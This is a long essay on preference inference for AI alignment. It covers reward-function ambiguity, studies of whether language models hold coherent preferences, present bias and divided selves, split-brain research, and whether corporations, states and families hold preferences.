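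3. Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
4. Each of the three pairs consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, such as "score whatever this person does as 1". All three are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
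5. The pair we would call correct has to include more than the behaviour, because it says which choices were mistakes and how bad they were. In one well-known experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people really wanted has to correct for this by the right amount each time.

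Suppose the shortest description of somebody's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits, the few extra lines take 100, and the judgements about mistakes take 10,000. A rule that halves a theory's probability for each additional bit then favours each of the three pairs of planner and reward function over the correct pair by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰⁰. Even if we found the correct pair, reversing the signs of both its planner and its reward function would give another pair of nearly the same length, with all the person's preferences reversed.

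Step five is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures. The rest of the argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct pair is a single character. Penalising slow programs doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the correct pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs but admit mixtures of them.

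In physics this kind of tie doesn't matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay about the theorem, points out that if a rival to general relativity made exactly the same predictions, we could use either. But an AI that wants to please the tea drinker should bring tea if the drinker is competent and coffee if the drinker is perverse. Dennett's two interpreters of Ella, by contrast, disagreed about some of what she would do, so her behaviour could show that one of them was wrong.

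### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People regularly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions we didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and think a few simple ones might be enough to infer preferences from behaviour.

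The obvious candidate is the assumption that people are roughly competent at getting what they want. De Font-Reaulx's proposal builds on this by adding what we already know about a person's beliefs and values. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies and we know he hates them, we should conclude that he picked up the wrong can. We can also infer some values from others. Suppose Miriam values catching flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 10 percent to 4 percent. The vaccine should then be worth 6 to her, because it reduces her expected loss from 10 to 4. The same kind of inference lets us be confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen them near one.

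This is a better answer to the worry that behaviour covers too few situations than to the theorem. Miriam's perverse twin, who wants the flu and always defeats her own purposes, would get the same vaccination. We dismiss the twin because we assume that people pursue their goals rather than undermine them. That assumption is reasonable, but more detailed ones are difficult to get right. Tan and colleagues warn that a model with a list of known biases depends on what psychologists have discovered so far. A model that learns people's biases along with their preferences needs some limit on what counts as a bias, or it can't rule out people like the twin.

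Asking people what they prefer does not solve the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and a description of everything a person would do includes everything they would say. When asked for an order, the perverse tea drinker says "tea". Assuming that people answer sincerely would break the tie, but that is another normative assumption. It is also only approximately true, because the order of the questions can change people's answers about their own values.

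Biology might help because people have similar brains and can use their own reasoning as a guide to someone else's. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show why the inner workings matter. Alice holds a strong hand against Bob and calls. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her call is the same either way, but her reasoning is different. We could tell which reasoning she used if we could look inside her brain and knew what its parts represented, but we mostly don't know that for human brains.

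An AI may not need a brain like ours to learn our normative assumptions. It can learn them as facts about us from a large record of people explaining one another's behaviour, as an alien could learn a country's laws. The competent reading of the tea drinker would then be natural for any mind that studied how humans talk about each other, but not for one that studied only what they do.

### Wants that depend on the surroundings

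Some alignment researchers think the search for the correct pair is mistaken, because humans are agents only in the loose sense that a thermostat is one. We can say that a simple thermostat wants the house to be warm. But if somebody blocks the vents to the upper floor, it does nothing about them, as if it had only ever cared about downstairs. Each time we correct the description to cover more situations, it looks less like a goal and more like a wiring diagram, until the thermostat "wants" to send a signal whenever one voltage is lower than another.

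A person in our ancestors' surroundings behaves as if they want fresh fruit. With crisps available, they behave as if they want whatever tastes good, and after taking heroin, as if they want more heroin. Each description works within limits, and nothing singles out one level of detail as the right one for describing the person's true values. On this view, we can't program a system to assume that humans are agents and infer what they want from there. It has to learn which descriptions of their desires humans would accept, and those descriptions may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

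The strongest reply is that people, unlike thermostats, can reflect on their desires. Someone who eats crisps may wish they didn't want them, and a good model of this person has to include the wish. Introspection gives us evidence that a thermostat can't provide, but it isn't a complete answer, because it produces sentences about what we want and not a ranking of every possible state of the world.

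Tan and colleagues also doubt that preferences are basic. They think people construct them from reasons and values, such as kindness or loyalty, that don't always reduce to a common scale. Someone choosing between a job abroad and caring for a parent may have no preference until they decide how to weigh the two. A utility function can record the resulting choice, but it leaves out the reasons. De Font-Reaulx similarly objects that a utility function can show that Miriam values both vaccination and health, but not that she values vaccination for the sake of health.

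For this reason, Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. This avoids having to specify everything a person prefers. But a good assistant still has to know some of a person's preferences, such as whether they want coffee or tea, so the proposal makes the problem smaller without removing it.

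### Do language models have preferences?

Both definitions can also be applied to language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model choosing at random would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 percent.

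Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function to each language model's choices. For GPT-4o, the function implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, although the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. They could also predict the utilities from the models' internal states, more accurately in larger models. They concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

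The first objection was that the models had no way to decline to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings don't replicate when models can say they are indifferent. In the paper's own surveys, trivial changes, such as listing the answers in reverse order, often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

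*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared how each model ranked the values in the abstract with how it ranked them in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Dropping those answers improved the match between the two rankings. For one model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them. The measured gap between what a model says and what it does therefore depends on which answers the researchers allow.

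A second objection is that the choices had no consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' stated principles with their decisions in concrete scenarios, but the scenarios were still hypothetical. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, the models picked the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, which also contradicted themselves less when choosing which of two questions to answer.

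Some models have a strong habit of choosing the first option, or the second, regardless of what the options are. Wang and colleagues remove the effect of this habit when they measure how strong a preference is, but not when they measure consistency. When they excluded the models with the strongest habit, the link between capability and consistency weakened for questions and largely disappeared for professional tasks. A strict behaviourist would count favouring the first option as a preference like any other. Calling it a bias assumes that it belongs to the planner (how the model chooses) and not to the reward function (what it prefers). *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of assumption explicit by estimating preferences together with a noisy choice rule that includes occasional random lapses.

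Models may also choose coherently between outcomes without working harder for the ones they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to some of seven models' choices, and these functions predicted 94.4 percent of the rest. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entries written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do their best raised the figure to 76.8 percent, so they had room to improve.

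This counts against a mentalist reading of the rankings, because we expect a desire to affect effort as well as answers. It isn't decisive, since a professional translator may work equally hard for a charity they love and one they find dull, and a model may not believe the sponsor is real.

Models show the same instability when they describe other people's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models what a described person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. An assistant that relied on such estimates could serve a person differently depending on how it framed the question.

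### Which notion is more natural

People who agree on the options can check a pattern of choices together, which makes the behaviourist notion of preference look more objective. But the options depend on how the chooser sees the situation. The pattern also includes the chooser's mistakes, and it offers little guidance in situations unlike those already observed.

The mentalist notion is the better candidate for a natural abstraction. Someone who wants tea chooses it, asks for it, walks further to get it and is annoyed when it runs out. An observer could infer the same hidden variable from any of these separate kinds of evidence, as we can recognise a dog from its genome or its bark. The language models tested so far fit this pattern less well, since their choices, statements and efforts often suggest different preferences.

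One drawback is that the variable has no label. The theorem about natural latents guarantees only that two observers' variables determine each other. In the example of the person with two goals, an observer who thought the person chose the opposite of what they wanted would find the same variable with "saving money" and "saving time" swapped. We have to supply the assumption that people are roughly competent. The other drawback is that where the evidence conflicts, there may be no preference to find. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students may have had no preference between the two bets until somebody asked, and an AI acting for them would then determine their preference by its choice of question.

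## Several selves in one person

A person's preferences can depend on when we ask as well as how we ask. Suppose somebody counts every reward that comes later than today at half its value. Offered 100 today or 150 tomorrow, they take the 100, because the 150 is worth only 75 to them now. If we ask about the same two payments a month ahead, they halve both, compare 50 with 75, and choose the 150. The payments haven't changed, and the person has learned nothing in between. An assistant that manages their money has to follow either last month's ranking or today's.

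Economists call this pattern present bias. It suggests that the preference-holder, the unit whose preferences might count, could be something smaller than a person.

### Ways of dividing a person

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz showed that people's plans stay the same over time only if each extra day of waiting shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion. Someone who discounts rewards by 10 percent per day values 150 tomorrow at 135 and prefers it to 100 today. If both rewards are delayed by a month, their values shrink by the same factor, so the person still prefers the 150.

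David Laibson's model of present bias, which Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, analyse, adds a penalty on everything that isn't happening now:

Uₜ = u(cₜ) + β × Σ δᵏ⁻ᵗ u(cₖ)

The sum runs over all times k later than t. Here cₖ is what the person consumes at time k, u is how much they value it, δ is the steady discount for each period of waiting, and β is the extra penalty. In the example, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. Economists often treat such a person as a series of selves, one for each date. The model fits some rewards better than others. In a 2015 experiment, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found little present bias in choices about money, but a clear tendency to put off tedious work.

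Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin instead divided the person by function. In their 1981 model, a planner cares about the person's whole life, while a series of doers each care only about the present. The planner manages the doers much as an employer manages staff, by restricting their options (such as locking savings into a pension) or by changing their incentives (such as through guilt).

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thought of a person as a set of competing interests, such as an interest in health and an interest in the next cigarette. Each has brought rewards in the past, and the interest in the cigarette wins when the cigarette is available soon. He argued that people resist by treating one choice as a precedent for many. Suppose the person in the example expects today's choice to settle ten similar ones. Taking the 100 each time is worth 100 now plus nine later payments valued at 50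 each, or 550 in total. Waiting each time is worth ten payments valued at 75 each, or 750, so the person waits.

Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on bargaining, described self-control as a contest between rivals who take turns in command. In one of his examples, a woman asks her doctor before childbirth to refuse her an anaesthetic, then demands it during labour. Schelling saw no general rule for deciding which request the doctor should obey.

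### The cold-water experiment

Daniel Kahneman distinguishes the self that lives through an experience from the self that remembers it. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which 32 male students put one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they put the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds and kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The researchers varied which trial came first and which hand the students used for each.

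The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. During the trials they had also reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, where it then fell by 2.65 points during the extra half minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial, which makes about two thirds across both experiments.

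Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a rule from their earlier studies. People judge a past episode roughly by averaging the pain at its worst moment and at its end, and largely ignore its length. If we treat the readings at 60 seconds as the worst, the short trial scores 8.4 and the long one about 7.0, although the long one included all the pain of the short one and more.

The experiment is weaker evidence for two selves than it may seem. Kahneman and colleagues think the students relied on their memories to judge which trial had hurt less, not that they were willing to suffer for a nicer memory. They also think most would have taken a dry towel after 60 seconds if offered one. On this account the students had one goal, avoiding pain, but their memories misled them. An assistant could point out the mistake and ask them to choose again.

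Some people might still choose the long trial after hearing this. Kahneman and colleagues describe a doctor who could add a period of milder pain to a procedure so that patients remember it as less unpleasant. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but patients who had tried both versions would probably choose to repeat the longer one. The researchers doubt there is a simple answer to which preference is authoritative.

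### Whose ranking should count

One proposal is to trust the ranking people have from a distance. For present bias this means dropping β from the formula, so the 150 always ranks higher. This assumes that the pull of the present is a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel point out that somebody could equally argue that we appreciate a reward properly only when it is near, and overthink it from far away. We can't tell from the choices alone who is right, so treating β as an error rather than as part of what the person wants is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed we need.

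Bernheim and Rangel propose that we follow people's choices only where those choices don't conflict. Under their rule, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They prove that these judgements never form a cycle. The rule treats a choice as mistaken only if we have already excluded the situation in which the person made it.

The drawback is that many pairs go unranked, including 100 today and 150 tomorrow. With β at 0.5, a payment tomorrow has to exceed 200 to count as better than 100 today, and a payment in two days has to exceed 400. To see why 300 in two days is not enough, consider a person choosing between that and 100 today. In a straight choice they would wait, since half of 300 is 150. But if they could switch tomorrow to an immediate 160, they would do so, because 160 is more than half of 300. Today they foresee this, and 160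 tomorrow is worth only 80 to them, so they take the 100 even though 300 was available.

The threshold doubles with every day of delay, reaching 102,400 for a payment ten days away. Bernheim and Rangel accept that, for someone with noticeable present bias from day to day, the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement. We can rank more pairs by excluding situations that confuse or manipulate the person, but then we have to justify each exclusion.

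Another approach is to weigh the selves against each other. If we add up the values for today's self and the self of a month ago, the 100 scores 100 + 50 and the 150 scores 75 + 75, so they tie. If we instead count today's self and one self for each of the thirty days before, the 150 wins by 2,325 to 1,600. The result depends on how finely we divide the calendar, and nothing about the person determines how to divide it.

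Requiring all the selves to agree avoids the need for weights, but it leaves the two payments unranked because the selves disagree about them. Oddly, if each self cares only about the present and the future, saving everything for the last day of life also counts as an optimal plan, even for somebody with no present bias. This is because any other plan would leave the last self with less.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit denied that the whole person is the basic unit. He argued that what matters between a person now and the same person later is their psychological connection, including memories, intentions and character, and that this connection comes in degrees. He imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks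 her to cancel it. Parfit thought she could reasonably see herself as bound to the young man and believe that the older one could not release her.

This view helps little with the two payments, because a person is connected almost completely to who they were a month ago. It is more useful over decades. A heavy smoker at twenty may be only weakly connected to the patient they become at seventy, and Parfit concluded that such imprudence resembles harming another person. But connection fades gradually, so we can't use it to determine where one self ends and the next begins.

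### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, treats conflict between parts as normal for any agent. His essay *Coalitional agency* describes an agent as a set of goals that bargain with one another. Because simple goals gain influence early, they can keep it after more sophisticated goals develop, as childhood ambitions sometimes do in adults.

In 2025 Ngo extended this into a sketch of a general theory, in which agents are made of smaller agents that both compete and cooperate, and these are made of smaller ones still. The parts would bet against each other about what will happen, bid for control of actions, and vote on values. He objects to the standard alternative, maximising a weighted sum of what the parts want. Suppose one part of a person wants to work, another wants to rest, and each values every extra hour of its own activity equally. A weighted sum then gives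 the whole day to the part with the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, every division of the day scores the same. The objection is weaker if each extra hour matters less than the one before, because a weighted sum can then favour a mix of work and rest.

Ngo's other reason is that parts could exaggerate how much they want something, so the rules must make honesty worthwhile. This applies only if the parts have their own beliefs and aims. He defines a subagent as a cluster of beliefs and goals that is roughly internally consistent. A strict standard of consistency might limit a subagent to a person's beliefs and desires about one object, while a looser standard allows a whole ideology. Two observers with different standards would therefore find different numbers of subagents in the same person.

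There is also no agreed mathematical account of how agents combine into larger ones. *Hierarchical Agency*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that we lack a good theory in which the parts and the whole are both agents in the same sense. A vote, for example, produces a decision, but that doesn't make the voters a single agent.

### Do the parts know different things?

If the parts of a person were agents, we would expect some of them to have information that others lack. But today's self and tomorrow's self share nearly all their memories, and planner and doer share them at every moment. Someone who hides the biscuits from their later self will still know where they are, so they have to rely on a lock, distance or another person to keep from eating them.

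Laibson's formula also predicts the same behaviour whether we imagine many selves or one person whose valuations shift with time. Bernheim and Rangel hold that one decision-maker selects one course of consumption over a lifetime, even when economists model this as a game between selves. Commitment doesn't seem to require a separate planner either. In experiments Ainslie published in 1974, some pigeons learned to peck a key that prevented a tempting option from appearing later. For ordinary adults, then, planners, doers and daily selves look like useful ways to model one person.

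### Split brains

People whose brain hemispheres have lost their main connection are a harder case, because the hemispheres can have different information. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the hemispheres. Each hemisphere processes the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people the left one controls speech. In the classic experiments, patients said they had seen nothing when a picture appeared on their left, but they picked out the matching object with their left hand.

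*Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence from split-brain patients. One patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and couldn't explain why. In another test, researchers showed him a number on that side. He guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down, until he reached the right answer. This looks like two agents exchanging messages, although Joe may have known the number and had trouble saying it.

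*Split brain* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) challenged the classic view with extensive tests of two patients. Neither could compare pictures shown on opposite sides of the visual field, but both could report when something appeared anywhere in it. The researchers concluded that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness was not. Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga replied that one hemisphere may be cueing the other, for instance through tiny movements of the eyes or face.

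Researchers from both sides of this dispute contributed to the 2020 review. They agree that perception is largely split and that control of responses is largely unified under some conditions, but they disagree about whether there are one or two conscious agents. Some philosophers have suggested intermediate answers, such as two agents who share some of their experiences.

De Haan and colleagues propose asking a patient to choose silently among four options and to signal the choice by imagining something different for each. A scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents choosing at random would agree about a quarter of the time. Frequent agreement would be harder to interpret, because two agents with the same history might prefer the same options.

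It is also unclear how much of the connection must survive for the two hemispheres to act as one. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares three patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely with one who still had about a centimetre of it. The three showed the classic failures to pass information between hemispheres. The fourth showed none in tests of vision, touch, spatial skill and language, although the researchers had expected him to pass only the visual tests. This is a single case, and he had had about six years to adapt, compared with six months to three years for the others. Still, it suggests that a narrow channel can be enough.

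Researchers also disagree about whether the conscious mind is unified in healthy brains. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a 2026 paper, argues that this unity is only apparent and doesn't depend on the corpus callosum.

Most of these experiments test what each hemisphere perceives, and much less is known about whether the hemispheres want different things. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. They don't report a second personality, but we may be hearing only from the half of the brain that controls speech. Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave much as other people do and say they feel unchanged. Even if a patient has two sets of beliefs, an assistant could serve both by saying aloud whatever it shows on a screen.

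### When the person is the right unit

The whole person is the most stable of these units. The number of daily selves depends on the calendar, and the number of subagents depends on the standard of consistency used. The usual ways of drawing a healthy adult's boundary, however, nearly agree. A person's parts also live with the same consequences. Illness or an empty bank account affects the planner and the doers equally, and it affects both hemispheres equally. An AI system therefore has good reason to treat the person as one preference-holder in matters of health, safety, property, promises and responsibility.

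The person is a poor unit for analyzing the disputes that started this inquiry, because one person may have no single ranking of the options. An assistant might try to stay neutral by making every change of plan take effect a day later. The person in the first example would then always decide about the two payments at least a day ahead, and so would always choose the 150. This rule requires no theory of selves and no judgment that anyone is wrong, but it always favors the earlier ranking.

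## Corporations, states and families as holders of preferences

A group may hold a definite view that most of its members reject. Courts, companies and governments announce positions and act on them for years, and other people plan around them. An individual, meanwhile, may have no single ranking of their options. An AI system that identified agents by what best predicts behaviour would probably find some such groups as well as the people in them.

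### The case that some groups are agents

In the 1980s the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can act in its own right because it has an internal decision structure, the posts and rules that turn employees' actions into company decisions. Christian List and Philip Pettit built a general theory on this idea in *Group Agency* (2011).

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives the main argument that some organised groups are agents. Social scientists cannot make sense of what these groups do without treating them as agents, and if we can't explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking it has that property. Physicists accept gravity for the same reason.

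According to List, a group is an agent only if it represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because they have no shared goals. Strikers act together, but each worker's own reasons explain the strike. A firm that maximises profit, however, may fit the economists' model of a rational agent better than any human does.

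This is close to Dennett's test, except that List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. The first premise is easier to dispute, because a sceptic can say that a full account of the members would explain everything the group does. The discursive dilemma is List and Pettit's main reason for thinking that, in such an account, we can't simply derive the group's views from the members' views.

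### Three judges

Legal theorists first noticed the problem in courts, and *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) extended it to any group that avows purposes. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a client damages. By law, he does if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
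| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict each other. If the court follows the majority on the contract and the breach, it must award damages that two of the three judges oppose. If it follows the majority on damages, it must deny either the contract or the breach, even though two judges accept each one. Either way, a consistent court has to hold a view that most of its members reject.

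A court that votes on each condition separately can even award damages when all three judges think it shouldn't. Suppose the law also requires that the client lost money, and each judge thinks a different one of the three conditions fails. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, so the court awards damages.

In a second panel, Judge A votes as before, but B and C deny both the contract and the breach. As in the table, one judge favors damages and two oppose them. But a court that votes on the conditions awards damages in the first case and refuses them in the second. So knowing only each judge's opinion on damages is not enough to work out the court's position.

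List and Pettit conclude that a group's view on a question depends, in general, on the procedure and on its members' views on all the connected questions, not just on their views on that question. The judges in the table, for example, would have refused damages if they had voted on damages directly. List and Pettit also proved that, for linked questions like these, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of members' views, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group views.

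None of this requires a mind floating above the members. Once we fix the procedure and everything the members think, the group's views follow.

### The individualist reply

Individualists accept the arithmetic but deny that it shows there is another agent. Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, defends an analysis on which a sentence about what a group did is about several agents who each contributed to what was done. Johannes Himmelreich had offered the discursive dilemma as a counterexample, and Ludwig replies that it works only against a simplified version of the analysis. The award of damages seems easy to explain in individualist terms, since three people agreed to a voting rule and applied it, and none of them had to want the result.

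A second reply is that members vote strategically. Judge B believes the contract was valid but opposes damages, and sees that honest voting will lead to them. If B votes against the contract instead, the court finds it invalid by two to one and refuses damages. Anyone who treats the court as a single mind forming its own opinion will miss this reason for the verdict.

This is a good reason not to read every verdict as a sincere belief of the court, but the verdict is still useful for prediction. A builder planning his next contract has to know what the court ruled, but can ignore why Judge B voted that way. The individualist can better explain how the ruling came about, while the group-level description is often better for predicting its consequences. Both sides argue mostly about concepts. Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's logical arguments with the experiments that Tomasello and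 his colleagues use to study how human group behaviour arises.

### Corporations

Companies and similar organisations have the strongest claim to be agents, because they have written decision procedures and the law already treats many of them as persons for some purposes. Their commitments can also outlast everyone who made them. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, imagine someone who promises the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme. If all the staff who dealt with the promise leave, the obligation stays with the university and does not follow them. An observer could learn of this commitment from the university's dealings in either this year or the next, and a natural latent over time requires this kind of redundancy. A company's goals may be less stable, since a new owner can change them in a day.

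A company's conduct is sometimes hard to explain by pointing to individuals. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible if it meets three conditions. It must be able to judge its choices by moral standards and respond to those judgements, have the information it needs to do so, and control what it does. A company with a working ethics committee might meet these conditions. That would make it answerable for a disaster like this one, but would not show that anyone should care, for the company's own sake, about what it wants.

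### States

In *The state as person in international theory*, Wendt (2004) observes that nearly all scholars of international relations accept that states can be described as having beliefs, interests and identities, although they agree on little else. He argues that this description is more than a figure of speech. He uses "actor" and "person" as synonyms, so his claim that states are persons concerns agency and does not settle whether they have the moral standing of human beings.

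Wendt's critics object for several reasons. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005) argues that he offers a false choice between treating a state as nothing more than its individual members and treating it as a person in a thin sense that leaves out moral criteria. It also doubts that any real state is the perfect corporate agent he describes, and argues that such a state would be suspect if it existed. Neumann (2004), in *Beware of organicism*, criticizes Wendt's further claim that states have a sense of self. Hone, in *The State-as-Person in International Relations Theory*, argues that the state is a real social structure, but that calling it a person is a metaphor people use to understand it.

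The dispute matters when a state changes course, as when a new government withdraws from a treaty that the last one signed. On Wendt's view, we can say that the state changed its mind, as a person might. If state personhood is only a metaphor, different people have taken over the same offices, and there may be no continuing preference to track. The treaty is easier to track because it binds the state until somebody formally ends it. States therefore look more like stable holders of commitments than of preferences, at least where governments alternate.

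### Families

Families have no constitution or voting rules, but economists have often modelled a household as one decision-maker with one set of preferences. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, tested a prediction of this model called income pooling, which is that what a couple buys depends on their total income and not on which of them receives it.

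This is difficult to test because spouses' incomes are usually related to the spending being studied. For example, a mother who earns more may also need clothes for work. A policy change in the United Kingdom avoided this problem by transferring a substantial child allowance from husbands to wives in the late 1970s. Using Family Expenditure Survey data, Lundberg and colleagues found strong evidence that spending shifted at the same time towards women's and children's clothing, relative to men's.

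A later analysis of individual households' records, covering a wide range of goods, also suggested that mothers and children had gained at the fathers' expense. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because fashions and prices were changing too. However, the analysis found no similar shift among childless married couples, who faced the same shops and prices but received no child allowance.

Although the pooling model fails, couples may still decide things together, perhaps by bargaining, with the one who brings in more money having more say. A household would then resemble a market, whose response to an offer depends on who holds the wealth. An AI that inferred a family's preferences from its receipts would learn partly what its members want and partly who controls the money. The inferred preferences would change if money moved from one member to another, even if everyone still wanted the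 same things.

Governments face the same difficulty when they try to measure who benefits from a policy. *Gender inequality in expenditure* (2025) explains that researchers cannot observe how households divide their resources, so they usually assume equal shares. If two parents spend an extra £30 entirely on their only child, researchers using this assumption would count only £10 of it as the child's.

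### An agent need not be someone who matters

List distinguishes derivative from non-derivative rights. A university has derivative rights, such as the right to own buildings and sign contracts, because society benefits when it has them. Human beings have non-derivative rights because they matter in themselves. List proposes that groups should have only derivative rights, and only where these serve beings who matter in themselves.

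If agency gave an entity moral standing, a group with the abilities of a human being would deserve the same standing as one. List avoids this conclusion by requiring phenomenal consciousness, or at least the potential for it. An entity is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that entity. On this view, agency alone gives a company no moral standing of its own. A company that also has moral judgement, information and control can be responsible for what it does, but it still isn't owed anything for its own sake.

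A value target needs some condition on whose preferences count. Lovett and Riedener point out that if welfare consists in the satisfaction of desires, organisations could have welfare too, because their desires can be satisfied. A system told to satisfy the preferences of all agents would then have to satisfy oil companies' preferences as well as people's.

List argues on empirical grounds that existing companies are not conscious. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2016) and the later paper both rely on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system integrates information. The departments of a company have nothing comparable to the dense, fast feedback between parts of the mammalian brain. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on a disputed theory of consciousness.

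### Is the United States conscious?

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, shows how hard it is to exclude groups without such a theory. He argues that materialists, who think that consciousness depends only on how physical things are organised, should accept that rabbits are conscious, because rabbits' brains and bodies are so much like ours. They should also accept that aliens who behaved like us would be conscious even if their bodies were very different, since denying it would be prejudice in favour of Earth. Insisting that a conscious being's parts must all be joined in one place would be a similar prejudice.

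If materialism is true, the United States seems to qualify as conscious. It processes a vast amount of information, responds to its environment, pursues goals, monitors itself, and issues statements about its own condition. Schwitzgebel treats this more as a challenge than a discovery, and leaves open whether we should accept the conclusion, give up materialism, look for a good reason to keep materialism without the conclusion, or become more sceptical about this style of argument.

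Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes that a group can't be conscious if it contains conscious members who stand in a certain functional relation to the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that the principle may not exclude actual groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members, and that it looks ad hoc. The third objection is the most damaging to the idea that the class of conscious beings is natural, because a rule adopted to exclude countries reflects our wish to exclude them rather than a natural boundary.

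### Counting the same people twice

If a firm's preferences count in addition to its members', the members' preferences may be counted twice. Suppose a firm's ten members want to build a warehouse on a field, thirteen neighbours are against it, and everyone cares equally. If only people count, the neighbours win 13 to 10. If the firm counts as one more preference-holder, the neighbours still win, 13 to 11. But if the members registered three more companies with the same aim, the warehouse would win 14 to 13 without anyone changing their mind. If there were only one firm but its weight matched its membership, the warehouse would win 20 to 13.

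The simplest solution is to count only the members. Lovett and Riedener reach this solution when they consider whether Goldman Sachs should have a vote. They argue that the bank has no claim to a vote because it has no welfare. Its executives might like it to vote, but everyone else has a strong interest in the executives not getting an extra say.

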